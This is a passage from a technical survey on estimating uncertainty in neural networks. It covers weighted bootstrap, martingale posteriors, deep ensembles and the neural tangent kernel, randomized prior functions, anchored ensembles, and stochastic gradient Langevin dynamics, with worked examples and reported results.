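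In the example I/J is 4, so every power below 1/4 predicts better than random weights. A power of exactly 1/4 gives θ the correct variance of 0.04. Lower powers give a larger variance, which improves the predictions because the model's are too narrow. The model predicts a new measurement with variance 1 plus the variance of θ, but the true variance is 4, so extra spread in θ makes up some of the difference. The divergence is 0.81 nats for the posterior, 0.77 for random weights and 0.76 for a power of 0.2. It falls almost to zero at a power of about 0.003, where the variance of θ is 3. This variance gives an excellent prediction of the next measurement but far overstates the uncertainty about the mean, which 100 measurements have determined to within a few tenths. A good predictive score is therefore weak evidence that the spread of the parameters is right.

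Lyddon and colleagues use random weights to choose the power η, by matching the total information in the two distributions. This recovers η = 1/4 in the example, but a single power cannot correct several parameters separately. For two means whose true variances are 4 and 1, their formula gives η = 0.625, so both means get a posterior variance of 0.016. The correct values are 0.04 and 0.01.

### Adding a prior

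The procedure so far has no prior to constrain θ where data are missing. The simplest remedy adds a fixed penalty, −w₀ log π(θ), to the weighted loss. Pompe shows that w₀ = 1 is right for a correct model but not in general. In the example of the mean, the loss overstates the information in each measurement by a factor of 4, so the penalty needs w₀ = 4 to have the right influence. With a N(0, 1) prior, the estimate is then 100/104 of the sample mean, exactly as in the posterior with the true variance. With w₀ = 1, it would be 100/101.

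In another version, Newton and colleagues also multiply the penalty by a random weight. This varies the strength of the penalty across members but not the location of its minimum. When there are no data on a parameter, every member therefore sets it to the prior's most probable value, and the spread is zero. The random prior draws of the previous section avoid this problem because they move the minimum.

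A third option is to add pseudo-data, which are T examples invented from a prior guess at the data distribution. The weights for all examples are drawn jointly from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 for each real example and c/T for each invented one, where c is the number of real observations the prior counts as. For ten heads in ten tosses, with c = 2 and many pseudo-tosses of a fair coin, the total weight on heads follows a Beta(11, 1) distribution, which is the exact posterior under a uniform prior. In a classification example, Nie and Ročková paired observed inputs with labels from a fair coin. These pseudo-data pull the coefficients towards zero because their labels are unrelated to the inputs. Pseudo-data can create spread in a region without real inputs only if some of the invented inputs lie there.

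Pseudo-data also work with some priors for which the penalised version fails. Pompe notes that when a prior has infinite density at the edge of the parameter space, for example at zero, the penalised version always returns that edge, regardless of the data.

### Replacing the refits with a generator

Each sample still costs a full training run. But the fitted parameter is a function of the weights, so a neural network can approximate that function. The network takes a vector of weights g and outputs a parameter G(g), and training minimises the weighted loss averaged over random draws of g:

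$$\min_G \; E_g\left[\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\ell\big(G(g), x_i\big)\right]$$

The best possible generator minimises the loss separately for every weight vector g. A sufficiently flexible generator therefore reproduces the refitted parameters exactly if each refit has a unique solution. After training, drawing a new sample takes one pass through the generator. To keep the generator's input small, Nie and Ročková divide the examples into 100 blocks and give all examples in a block the same weight.

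In their regression with 500 examples and 50 inputs, the methods compared as follows. Coverage and length are for 90% intervals for the nonzero coefficients, and time is how long each method took to produce 10,000 effective samples.

| Method | Coverage | Interval length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting with random weights | 95% | 1.89 | over 6 hours |
| Generator | 85% | 1.35 | 83 seconds |
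| Posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo | 38% | 0.54 | 25 minutes |

The generator is at least 260 times faster than refitting, but its intervals are 29% shorter and contain the true value less often. This is probably because variation in the input weights fades as it passes through the layers. The generator feeds the weights in again at every layer, which reduces the loss of variance but does not remove it. The shortfall made little difference for classification accuracy.

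A generator that outputs every parameter of a large network would itself be enormous. *Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) changes only the last step of the network. If the layers before the output produce S features, the method divides the training examples into S blocks and draws one random weight per block. During training, each weight multiplies both the losses of its block and one of the S features, so the network learns how its output should change when the loss emphasises different blocks. At prediction time, the network computes the features once and multiplies them by as many random weight vectors as the user wants. For the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 100 predictions per image took 1.9 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units in repeated passes through one network.

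The best evidence that this imitates the bootstrap comes from a regression problem small enough that Shin and colleagues could train 1,000 separate networks for comparison. Both methods gave 95% bands that contained the true function about 95% of the time. On rotated handwritten digits, 25 draws from their network had a test error of 14.5%, against 18.6% for 25 traditional bootstrap refits. Their network classified the digits better, but a method that reproduced the bootstrap would have had the same error. The draws also all share one set of learned features and one seed, so their spread does not include the effect of randomness in training.

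### Simulating future data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from a different account of why parameters are uncertain. Someone who had observed the entire population could simply compute the mean, or any other quantity. The uncertainty comes from the observations that are missing, so their method simulates them:

1. From the n observations, form a predictive distribution for the next one.
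2. Draw an observation from it, add it to the dataset, and update the predictive distribution.
3. Continue until the dataset is very large, then compute the quantity of interest from all of it.
4. Return to the n real observations and repeat for another sample.

If the predictive distribution comes from a prior and a likelihood, a theorem by Doob implies that this produces draws from the ordinary posterior. For example, the four observations in the previous section gave a posterior with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, so the predictive variance for a fifth observation is 1.2. The updated posterior mean is (8 + y₅)/6, which has variance 1.2/36, or 0.033. The posterior variance falls from 0.2 to 1/6, or 0.167, and the two variances add up to 0.2. Each further simulated observation lowers the posterior variance and raises the variance of the mean by the same amount, so the variance of the mean approaches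 0.2.

The advantage is that the predictive distribution need not come from a prior. This distribution must converge as simulated data accumulate, and the simulation should not shift it systematically in any direction. A sequence whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale, which gives the method its name. The simplest case is the Bayesian bootstrap, which starts with the observed values in an urn and repeatedly draws one and returns it with a copy. If this continues forever, the limiting proportions follow the Dirichlet distribution. Efron's bootstrap draws n values from the same urn, returning each without a copy, and computes the estimate from those n values alone. Because the urn gives zero probability to any value not yet observed, Fong and colleagues propose smoother predictive distributions. They leave open how the general method behaves under misspecification.

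Regression also requires choosing the inputs at which to simulate outcomes. Most methods reuse the observed inputs. *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* (2026) argues that this choice has received too little attention and matters particularly when there are many inputs. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) stops the simulation when the dataset has grown to ten times its original size, which leaves roughly a tenth of the variance unsimulated. It also finds that using one sequence of simulated inputs for all samples is much faster and changes the result little.

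### Martingale posteriors for networks

Reusing old data has another weakness when the network is large. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, prove that, under certain conditions, the Bayesian bootstrap and a deep ensemble can reach the same solutions when the network can classify every training example correctly. Once the network does so with near certainty, every example's gradient is almost zero, so multiplying it by a weight has almost no effect.

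Their alternative, MixupMP, treats data augmentation as a simulator of future images. Some of the simulated images are random crops and reflections of real images. The rest are blends, each a weighted average of two images, labelled with the same weighted average of their labels. A ratio r sets how much the blends count relative to the real images. With r = 0, the method is a deep ensemble with ordinary augmentation. The table gives results for four-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The log-loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct label, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

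| Ratio r | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Log-loss | Calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Log-loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deep ensemble) | 96.8% | 0.109 | 0.8% | 83.3% | 0.641 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 97.1% | 0.097 | 0.5% | 84.5% | 0.613 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.085 | 1.7% | 86.0% | 0.555 | 5.5% |
| Blends only | 97.6% | 0.172 | 9.7% | 84.5% | 0.677 | 13.3% |

A moderate share of blends improved accuracy and log-loss on both datasets, but calibration mostly got worse. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, r = 1 was best on all three measures. Some of the gain does not depend on ensembling, since blending also raised a single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 96.9%.

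The claim that the members are posterior samples is harder to accept. For simplicity, Wu and Williamson replace the random weights on the examples with their averages, so every member trains on a stream from the same fixed distribution. With an unlimited stream and a single best solution, all members would agree and the posterior would have no spread. Any remaining spread comes from finite training and the seeds, as in a deep ensemble.

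Other researchers take the predictive distribution from a pretrained network. *TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN, which predicts a missing entry in a table from the other rows, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) applies the method to the wider family of such models. The prior is then implicit in the network. *TabMGP* calls "martingale posterior" something of a misnomer, because a predictive rule that converges yields a posterior even if it is not a martingale.

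A network can also simulate its own future data. *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (2025) gives the underlying method, and Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) test it on classifiers in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*. Starting from a trained network, they pick a training input, draw a label from the network's predicted probabilities, and take a small gradient step towards that label. Because the labels come from the network itself, the gradient is zero on average, so the parameters move randomly with no consistent direction. The steps shrink over time until the parameters settle, and their final values are one posterior sample.

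How far they wander depends on how one scales the steps for different parameters. Zhumekenov and colleagues tried scaling by an estimate of the curvature for each parameter separately. They measured disagreement on a 20-parameter network, where Markov chain Monte Carlo could supply a reference for the region around one solution, and on a 47,154-parameter network for handwritten digits, where it could not:

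| Scaling of the steps | Disagreement, 20 parameters | Disagreement, 47,154 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.0002 |
| Curvature, computed once | 0.013 | 1.877 |
| Curvature, recomputed periodically | 0.014 | 0.174 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.012 | infeasible |

On the small network, both versions with curvature scaling came close to the reference, while unscaled steps produced about fifteen times too much disagreement. On the digits, by contrast, unscaled steps left the network practically unchanged, and scaling with a curvature computed once produced disagreement near the maximum of 2.3, although the averaged prediction still classified 98% of those images correctly. Zhumekenov and colleagues suspect that treating each parameter separately is too crude because it ignores how parameters act together. The full curvature matrix would need about 9 gigabytes even for this network,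 which is tiny by current standards.

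## Random initialisation and random prior functions

Each method so far makes ensemble members differ by perturbing the data or simulating more of it. A deep ensemble does neither, but its members still disagree, partly because each starts from different random weights. For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much of the random initialisation remains after training. The same calculation holds approximately for very wide networks, and it shows why an ordinary deep ensemble does not sample from a posterior.

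### What training leaves unchanged

Suppose a linear model $x^\top w$ has more weights than training examples, and we train it by gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$. The gradient $X^\top(Xw-y)$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step changes $w$ by a vector in their span. The part of $w$ perpendicular to all the inputs keeps its starting value, while the rest changes until the model fits every example.

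Let P be the projection that removes from a vector its part in the span of the data, $P = I - X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X$. Training from the starting weights $w_0$ then ends at

$$w_\infty = P w_0 + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$$

The second term is the same for every member. If the starting weights come from $N(0,\alpha^2 I)$, where α is the initialisation scale, the first term gives the prediction at x a variance across members of

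$$\alpha^2\,\|Px\|^2$$

For comparison, suppose $w$ has prior $N(0,\tau^2 I)$ and the targets contain no noise. The data then determine the component of $w$ in their span exactly, while the perpendicular component keeps its prior distribution. The posterior variance of the prediction is therefore $\tau^2\|Px\|^2$. Young (2026) proves both formulas in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* and concludes that the ensemble misstates the epistemic variance by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small.

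A case with two weights shows the size of the error. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 0) and target 2. Training moves the first weight to 2 and never changes the second. At the query (0.6, 0.8), a member predicts 1.2 plus 0.8 times its starting value for the second weight. With α = 0.1, the variance across members is 0.64 × 0.01 = 0.0064, whereas the posterior variance with τ = 1 is 0.64, a hundred times larger.

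The ensemble gets the relative spread right. Its variance and the posterior variance are both larger at (0, 1) than at the query, by the same factor, and both are zero at (1, 0). This is enough to identify the least familiar input, but not to construct an interval. Noisy targets add a second error. If the target had noise variance 1, the posterior variance at (1, 0) would be 0.5, but the ensemble's would still be zero.

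The loss here lacks the penalty that ensured a single minimum in the earlier linear examples, so the solution that training reaches depends on the initial weights.

Young tested the formula with 60 weights and 20 examples, training ensembles of 256 members at 11 initialisation scales between about 0.03 and 10. Over ten repeats, the median relative error was 1.9%, which is about the typical sampling error for a variance estimated from 2,560 draws. The ensemble variance equalled the posterior variance only where α equalled τ.

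A user could set α equal to τ, and with noiseless data the members would then be exact posterior samples. But people usually choose the initialisation scale to make training fast and stable, and have no reason to expect it to match their beliefs about the function.

Some researchers regard it as a defect that part of the random initialisation survives training. *Minnorm training* (2018) calls the directions that training leaves unchanged a "frozen subspace" and finds that test error in models with such a subspace grows with the scale of the initial weights. Its training method shrinks the weight components in this subspace to zero, so the error no longer depends on the initialisation. This helps a single model, but it would remove all the spread in a linear ensemble. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, has the same effect if training runs long enough.

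Part of this result holds for nonlinear networks too. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If all training inputs lie in a linear subspace and there is no penalty, the first-layer weights keep their starting values in every direction perpendicular to that subspace. For example, if a pixel is zero in every training image, the weights attached to it never change.

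### Wide networks as linear models

A network's output is not linear in its weights θ, but it is nearly linear close to the starting weights θ₀:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla f(x,\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x,\theta_0)$ lists how much the output at x changes with each weight, and it takes the place of the input vector in the linear model. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel:

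$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x,\theta_0)^\top\,\nabla f(x',\theta_0)$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and showed that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel becomes the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. Roughly, a very wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights remains accurate.

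*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) used this to describe the whole course of training. If $f_0$ is the network's function at the start and X now stands for the set of training inputs, training to convergence on squared error gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

The trained network is its starting function plus a correction for the errors that function made on the training inputs. At a training input, the correction removes the error entirely, so all members agree. At other inputs, some of the starting function remains. Before training, each output of a very wide network is a sum of many small random contributions, so it is Gaussian. The outputs remain Gaussian after training because training only applies a linear correction to them, as *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019)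 points out.

### The missing prior draws

This formula closely resembles the one for sampling a Gaussian process posterior, which adds a fitted correction to a random prior function. The sample is exact only if the prior function and the correction use the same kernel. In a wide network, the correction uses Θ, but the starting function has a different covariance, K, known as the neural network Gaussian process kernel.

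K is the part of Θ that comes from the last layer. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so the starting function is a random combination of that layer's features only. Training also changes the earlier layers, whose gradients supply further features, and the coefficients of these further features start at zero in every ensemble member. The ensemble therefore behaves like a linear model in which only some of the parameters were drawn from the prior.

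He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, add the missing draws. For each member, their procedure is:

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and replace its last layer with zeros. Call the result θ*.
3. Define the fixed function $\delta(x) = \nabla f(x,\theta_0)^\top\theta^*$.
4. Train the network so that the sum f + δ fits the targets, and use the sum for predictions.

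The function δ has covariance Θ − K, so the sum starts with covariance Θ, which matches the correction. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ. If the targets are noisy, the procedure also adds noise to them and penalises distance from θ₀. Adding δ takes few extra computing resources, since standard software can compute it without storing the full gradient.

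The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, with data at (1, 0) and a query at (0.6, 0.8). Take an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, scaled so that its starting outputs have variance 1 at both inputs. The known formulas for such a network give a covariance K of 0.678 between the two inputs. The kernel Θ is 2 at each input and 1.100 between them. The variances at the query, without noise, are:

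| Training method | Variance | Exact posterior? |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, ordinary ensemble | 0.56 | No |
| All layers, with δ added | 1.39 | Yes, for prior kernel Θ |
| Last layer only | 0.54 | Yes, for prior kernel K |

The last row describes a network whose earlier layers stay at their random starting values. Its predictions also follow an exact posterior, under a different prior, and their variance is close to that of the ordinary ensemble. So the ordinary ensemble's variance is too small only for someone whose prior is Θ. He et al. prove that the three variances always come in this order, and that the two methods that train all layers have the same mean. They add that one cannot say in general when the wider spread will help, because real models are always misspecified.

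Their experiments show benefits mainly on unfamiliar data. On a one-dimensional problem with 20 examples and networks 512 units wide, only the ensembles with δ matched the exact posterior's spread. The others were overconfident away from the data. The second test trained ensembles to predict delays from the first 700,000 flights of 2008, then tested them on later flights. Ordinary ensembles predicted slightly better than those with δ just after the training period, but worse for flights much later in the year. In the third test, ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits were also tested on images of letters, where any answer counted as wrong. Adding δ lowered the error among predictions with at least 60% confidence by over 15%, but led to about 0.2% more errors on digits.

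*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to random network distillation, which needs less computation. This method trains one network to match the output of a fixed random network on the training inputs, and uses the remaining error at a new input as a measure of novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit half the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. Replacing the fixed network with a function like δ turns the errors into posterior samples centred on zero. In their test with ten training examples, the gap between the errors and the ensemble variances fell steeply as the networks became wider.

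### Anchoring the weights

Another way to give an ensemble a prior is to pull each member's weights towards an anchor, its own random draw from the prior. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) call this anchored ensembling in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Each member minimises the sample-then-optimise loss without the noise on the targets. Leaving out the noise makes the ensemble's spread too small, as in the linear case.

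Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct this error, but the right width is infeasible to compute for a network. Pearce and colleagues therefore draw the anchors from the prior and identify two cases where the error disappears. The first is weights that have no effect on the fit to the training data. Networks have many of these, such as the weights leading out of hidden units that are inactive on every training input but active elsewhere. The second is perfectly correlated weights, where a change in one exactly compensates for a change in another.

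In a shorter workshop paper, *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles*, Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018) had argued that anchoring samples from the posterior whenever the network is wide enough, because the required extra anchor variance tends to zero. However, the prior variance of each weight also tends to zero as the network widens, so the extra variance can remain just as large relative to it. If the single parameter in the earlier example with four observations is replaced by the sum of H weights, each with prior variance 1/H, the posterior variance of the sum is still 0.2 and the anchored variance still 0.04, however large H is. The final version of the longer paper, published in 2020, claims only that anchoring gives the correct centre, with a variance that is generally too small.

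In practice, anchored ensembles came fairly close to exact inference. On Boston house prices, their divergence from the exact Gaussian process fell as networks became wider and more numerous, though a small difference remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units. On standard regression datasets, anchoring beat ordinary deep ensembles where the noise was very low. On the yacht dataset, its negative log-likelihood was 0.37, compared with 1.18 for ordinary ensembles. It did worse on several noisier datasets, such as song release years (3.60 against 3.35). This pattern fits the fact that leaving out target noise matters least when there is little noise. But the ordinary ensembles also estimated a separate noise level for each input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of anchoring.

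The choice of anchor matters more on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on pictures of clothing and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs. With no penalty, 30% of the predictions had at least 90% confidence. A penalty pulling the weights towards zero reduced this to 12%, and one pulling them towards random anchors reduced it to 7%.

Researchers disagree about whether training should start at the anchor. Pearce and colleagues got better results by drawing the starting weights separately from the anchor. Bobby He and colleagues start at the anchor, because the linear approximation to the network holds only near the starting weights and using one draw for both saves memory.

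### Prior functions in networks

Adding a random function to the output makes the separation between prior and start complete. For a network, the procedure of Osband and colleagues is as follows, with the scale β written out:

1. Draw starting weights for a trainable network f from a standard initialiser.
2. Perturb the data, by resampling or by adding noise to the targets.
3. Draw a second random network p and freeze its weights.
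4. Train f so that the sum f + βp fits the perturbed data.
5. Predict with the sum, and repeat with new draws for each member.

At the training inputs, f learns to cancel the prior function p and fit the targets. Where there are no data, the prediction depends on how f extrapolates and on p, which differs from member to member. The prior function is an ordinary random network, so this procedure, unlike that of He and colleagues, does not remove the mismatch between K and Θ, even for infinitely wide networks.

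Osband and colleagues use eleven data points between −1 and 1 to illustrate the need for a prior. The target is 5 at the last point and 0 at all the others. An ensemble that differed only in its starting weights fitted the points and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Resampling the data produced wide uncertainty to the right of the points, since some resamples omit the last point, but almost none to the left, where all the nearby targets are 0. Adding prior functions produced uncertainty on both sides.

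In an ordinary ensemble, the starting weights must let gradient descent work well and also provide all the spread away from the data, and these requirements can conflict. With a prior function, the user can keep the standard initialiser and adjust the spread through β. In the linear model, if the prior function has weights of variance 1, the total variance at x becomes $(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\|Px\|^2$. For the two-weight example with α = 0.1, a β of about 0.995 gives the correct posterior variance of 0.64. Osband and colleagues suggest another advantage over anchoring. A network has a huge number of weights but few outputs, so it makes sense to impose the prior on the outputs directly.

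The formula gives β only if τ is known. Osband and colleagues chose β by grid search on reinforcement-learning tasks. If β was too small, the members settled on a poor strategy too early; if it was large, they needed more data to overcome the prior. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) describes this scale as a statement of prior belief about uncertainty. With a fixed dataset, there may be little evidence for choosing β, because it matters most where there are no data, and held-out examples from the same source mostly resemble the training data. He and colleagues had a similar problem in classification, where the scale of the prior relative to the labels could trade accuracy on familiar data against caution on unfamiliar data.

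The kind of random network also affects where the spread appears. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that ReLU prior networks can leave a model confident and wrong in the gap between two clusters of data. These networks tend to be simple functions, so a trainable network that cancels them at the data also cancels them in the gap. The paper replaces them with random-feature networks, whose length scale sets how quickly the function varies. It measured how often an unfamiliar input received higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where chance is 0.5. The average over eight datasets was 0.844 with random features, 0.749 with conventional prior networks and 0.734 with resampling alone. The 0.844 result used a short length scale of 0.25, which lets members differ even close to the data. That helps to detect unfamiliar inputs, but does not show that the true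 function varies so quickly.

A more deliberate approach chooses the distribution over functions first. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that priors on weights are sensitive to settings such as their scale, and that the functions they imply are unclear. It instead trains the prior network to reproduce random functions from a chosen reference process, such as a Gaussian process, before freezing it. The user still has to choose the reference process but can inspect the functions it produces.

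### When networks learn features

The exact results for wide networks all assume that the kernel stays constant during training. Under this assumption, the features are the gradients at initialisation, which are random and never adapt to the data. Networks of practical size do learn features, and for many tasks this is a large part of why people use them.

Zanger and colleagues prove that two outputs of an infinitely wide network are statistically independent throughout training, even though they share every hidden layer. They attribute this independence to the absence of feature learning. In this limit, one network with many outputs could replace an ensemble of separate networks, but Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens at finite width. In an ordinary network, training on one output changes the hidden layers that the other outputs use, so their errors can be related.

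*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) measured how changes in the kernel during training affect attempts to infer the proton's internal structure from collision data. It compared reconstructions on test problems with a known answer. With the kernel of a randomly initialised network, the reconstruction substantially underestimated the peak of the true curve, and its uncertainty was far too small. With the kernel of the trained network, the uncertainties were about right or slightly too wide. The linear formula was therefore still useful in this problem, but only with features the network had learned from data.

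*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) uses a linear description of training to divide the variance of such fits into parts due to the starting weights, the data and the correlation between them. The share due to the starting weights depends on the type of quark and the length of training. The division is valid for the actual networks only to the extent that the linear description matches their training.

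He and colleagues also list the constant kernel as a limitation of their analysis. In their largest experiment, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Adding δ did not clearly improve detection of the unfamiliar images, although it had in the simpler experiment with digits and letters.

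## Noise from stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch for each step, so its gradients are noisy. This noise is a nuisance for the methods described so far, because each ensemble member should reach the minimum of its own perturbed loss. These methods use stochastic gradients only to save computation, as in the Gaussian-process samplers above. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep jittering around the minimum. Some researchers use this jitter as the posterior spread, so that one long run replaces the ensemble. Whether this works depends on the size of the jitter, which is easy to calculate for a single parameter.

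### The size of the jitter

Suppose the average loss per example is $a\theta^2/2$, with curvature a and its minimum at zero. A batch gives the gradient $a\theta + \xi$, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance c. A step with learning rate η then leads to

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

The new noise is independent of the current θ, so the variance changes from $v$ to $(1-\eta a)^2 v + \eta^2 c$. If ηa is between 0 and 2, it settles at the value that a further step leaves unchanged:

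$$v = \frac{\eta c}{a(2-\eta a)}$$

With a flat prior and a correct model, the posterior variance is $1/(na)$ for n examples. The two variances are equal only if

$$\eta = \frac{2}{a + nc}$$

For example, if the model estimates the mean of 100 measurements with known variance 1, using batches of ten drawn with replacement, then a = 1 and c = 0.1. The matching learning rate is 2/11, or about 0.18, which gives the correct variance of 0.01. With the same data, doubling the learning rate raises the variance to 0.022, and halving it lowers the variance to 0.0048. With 10,000 measurements, the posterior variance falls to 0.0001, but the jitter stays at 0.01 unless the user adjusts the learning rate for the larger n.

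The same jitter distorts an ensemble that uses stochastic gradients only to optimise. If each member trains on a resample of the 100 measurements at a learning rate of 0.18, the resampling and the jitter each contribute a variance of about 0.01, so the ensemble's variance is twice what it should be. Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training removes the excess.

### Many parameters

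Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, extended this calculation to many parameters. Let J be the curvature matrix of the loss and I the covariance of the gradient across examples, as in the section on random weights. For batches of size S, the covariance Σ of the jitter satisfies

$$\Sigma J + J\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{S}\, I$$

The result depends on four conditions: the batch noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant across the region the weights move through, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss in that region is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction.

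If the model is correct, then I = J and the jitter has variance η/(2S) in every direction, but the posterior variance is larger in directions with smaller curvature. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, their posterior variances are 1/n and 100/n. The single learning rate that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives both directions a variance of about 2/n, which is twice the correct value in the first and a fiftieth of it in the second.

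Replacing the learning rate with the matrix $(2S/n)\,I^{-1}$ corrects the shape, and Mandt and colleagues prove that under their conditions the iterates then have exactly the posterior covariance. By the same equation, $(2S/n)\,J^{-1}$ would give $J^{-1}IJ^{-1}/n$, the sandwich covariance produced by random weights. So when the model is wrong, the choice of matrix determines whether the noise in the iterates approximates the posterior or the bootstrap.

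They tested the theory on two linear regressions, with 11 and 8 features, and a logistic regression with 3. The table gives the estimated divergence from the posterior, where lower is better. The last row shows a method, described below, that adds noise deliberately.

| Method | Wine ratings | Protein structure | Skin detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| A learning rate per parameter | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
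| Full matrix | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

Only the full matrix works well on all three, but its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. This is manageable with 11 features but makes the matrix unusable for a large network.

### What optimiser settings do

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. In the calculation by Mandt and colleagues, this changes the size of the jitter but not its shape. With the usual fraction of 0.9, the jitter's variance is ten times as large at the same learning rate, so the learning rate must be ten times smaller to give the same variance as without momentum.

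Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Near a minimum the gradients are mostly noise, so this roughly means dividing by the noise's standard deviation. The best per-parameter learning rate divides by the noise's variance instead. In the two-direction example, the posterior variances differ by a factor of 100. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives both directions the same variance, and an adaptive optimiser would give them variances that differ by a factor of about 10.

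Weight decay adds curvature to the loss, as a Gaussian prior does. To match a prior with variance $\tau^2$, it should add curvature of $1/(n\tau^2)$ per example. But weight decay adds no noise, so a parameter that the data don't constrain shrinks to zero instead of keeping its prior variance. The same happens with target noise alone.

When training stops early, the weights still depend on their initial values as well as on the jitter. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, in a direction with curvature $a$, a fraction $(1-\eta a)^t$ of the initial distance from the minimum remains, and the jitter has reached a fraction $1-(1-\eta a)^{2t}$ of its final variance. At a learning rate of 0.18, a direction with curvature 1 has practically settled after 20 steps. With curvature 0.01, 83% of the initial distance remains even after 100 steps, and the jitter has reached only 30% of its final variance.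 The spread of an early-stopped ensemble therefore depends heavily on the initialisation scale in directions that the data determine poorly.

### Adding noise of the right size

An alternative to relying on batch noise is to add Gaussian noise of a known size at each step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed the update

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\nabla\log\pi(\theta) + \frac{n}{S}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\right) + z, \qquad z\sim N(0,\epsilon)$$

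The bracket estimates the gradient of the log posterior. The added noise z has variance equal to the step size ε, whereas the batch noise contributes a variance proportional to ε². As ε shrinks, the added noise dominates, and the iterates approach samples from the posterior. The user does not need to know the covariance of the batch noise, and the posterior does not have to be Gaussian. The added noise also acts on parameters that the data do not inform, so their samples have the full prior variance.

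At any finite step size, the spread is too large. For one parameter with a flat prior, the earlier derivation gives

$$v = \frac{1}{na}\cdot\frac{1+\epsilon n^2 c/4}{1-\epsilon na/4}$$

The numerator contains the leftover batch noise, and the denominator contains the error from taking discrete steps. In the example with 100 measurements, ε = 0.001 makes the variance 28% too large, and ε = 0.0001 reduces the error to about 3%. But with the smaller ε, each step closes only 0.5% of the distance to the minimum instead of 5%, so the chain needs ten times as many steps to produce a nearly independent sample.

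Welling and Teh estimated that crossing the posterior takes on the order of n/S steps, or one full pass through the data. In their demonstration, the method estimated a two-peaked posterior very accurately, but it used 10,000 passes for a model with two parameters and 100 observations. Mandt and colleagues later argued that no sampler that uses only stochastic gradients can produce independent samples faster than about one per pass.

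Researchers can also deliberately choose a noise level that does not sample the posterior. Multiplying the variance of the added noise by a temperature T gives the posterior only at T = 1, as *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes. A published method for reconstructing images from brain activity used 500 Langevin steps at a temperature of one millionth. Near a quadratic minimum, samples at that temperature have a thousandth of the posterior's standard deviation. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) reanalysed the method, compared the images before and after these steps, and found a negligible effect. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), Langevin training with weight decay γ corresponds to a Gaussian prior of variance T/γ, so lowering T without changing γ also narrows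 the prior.

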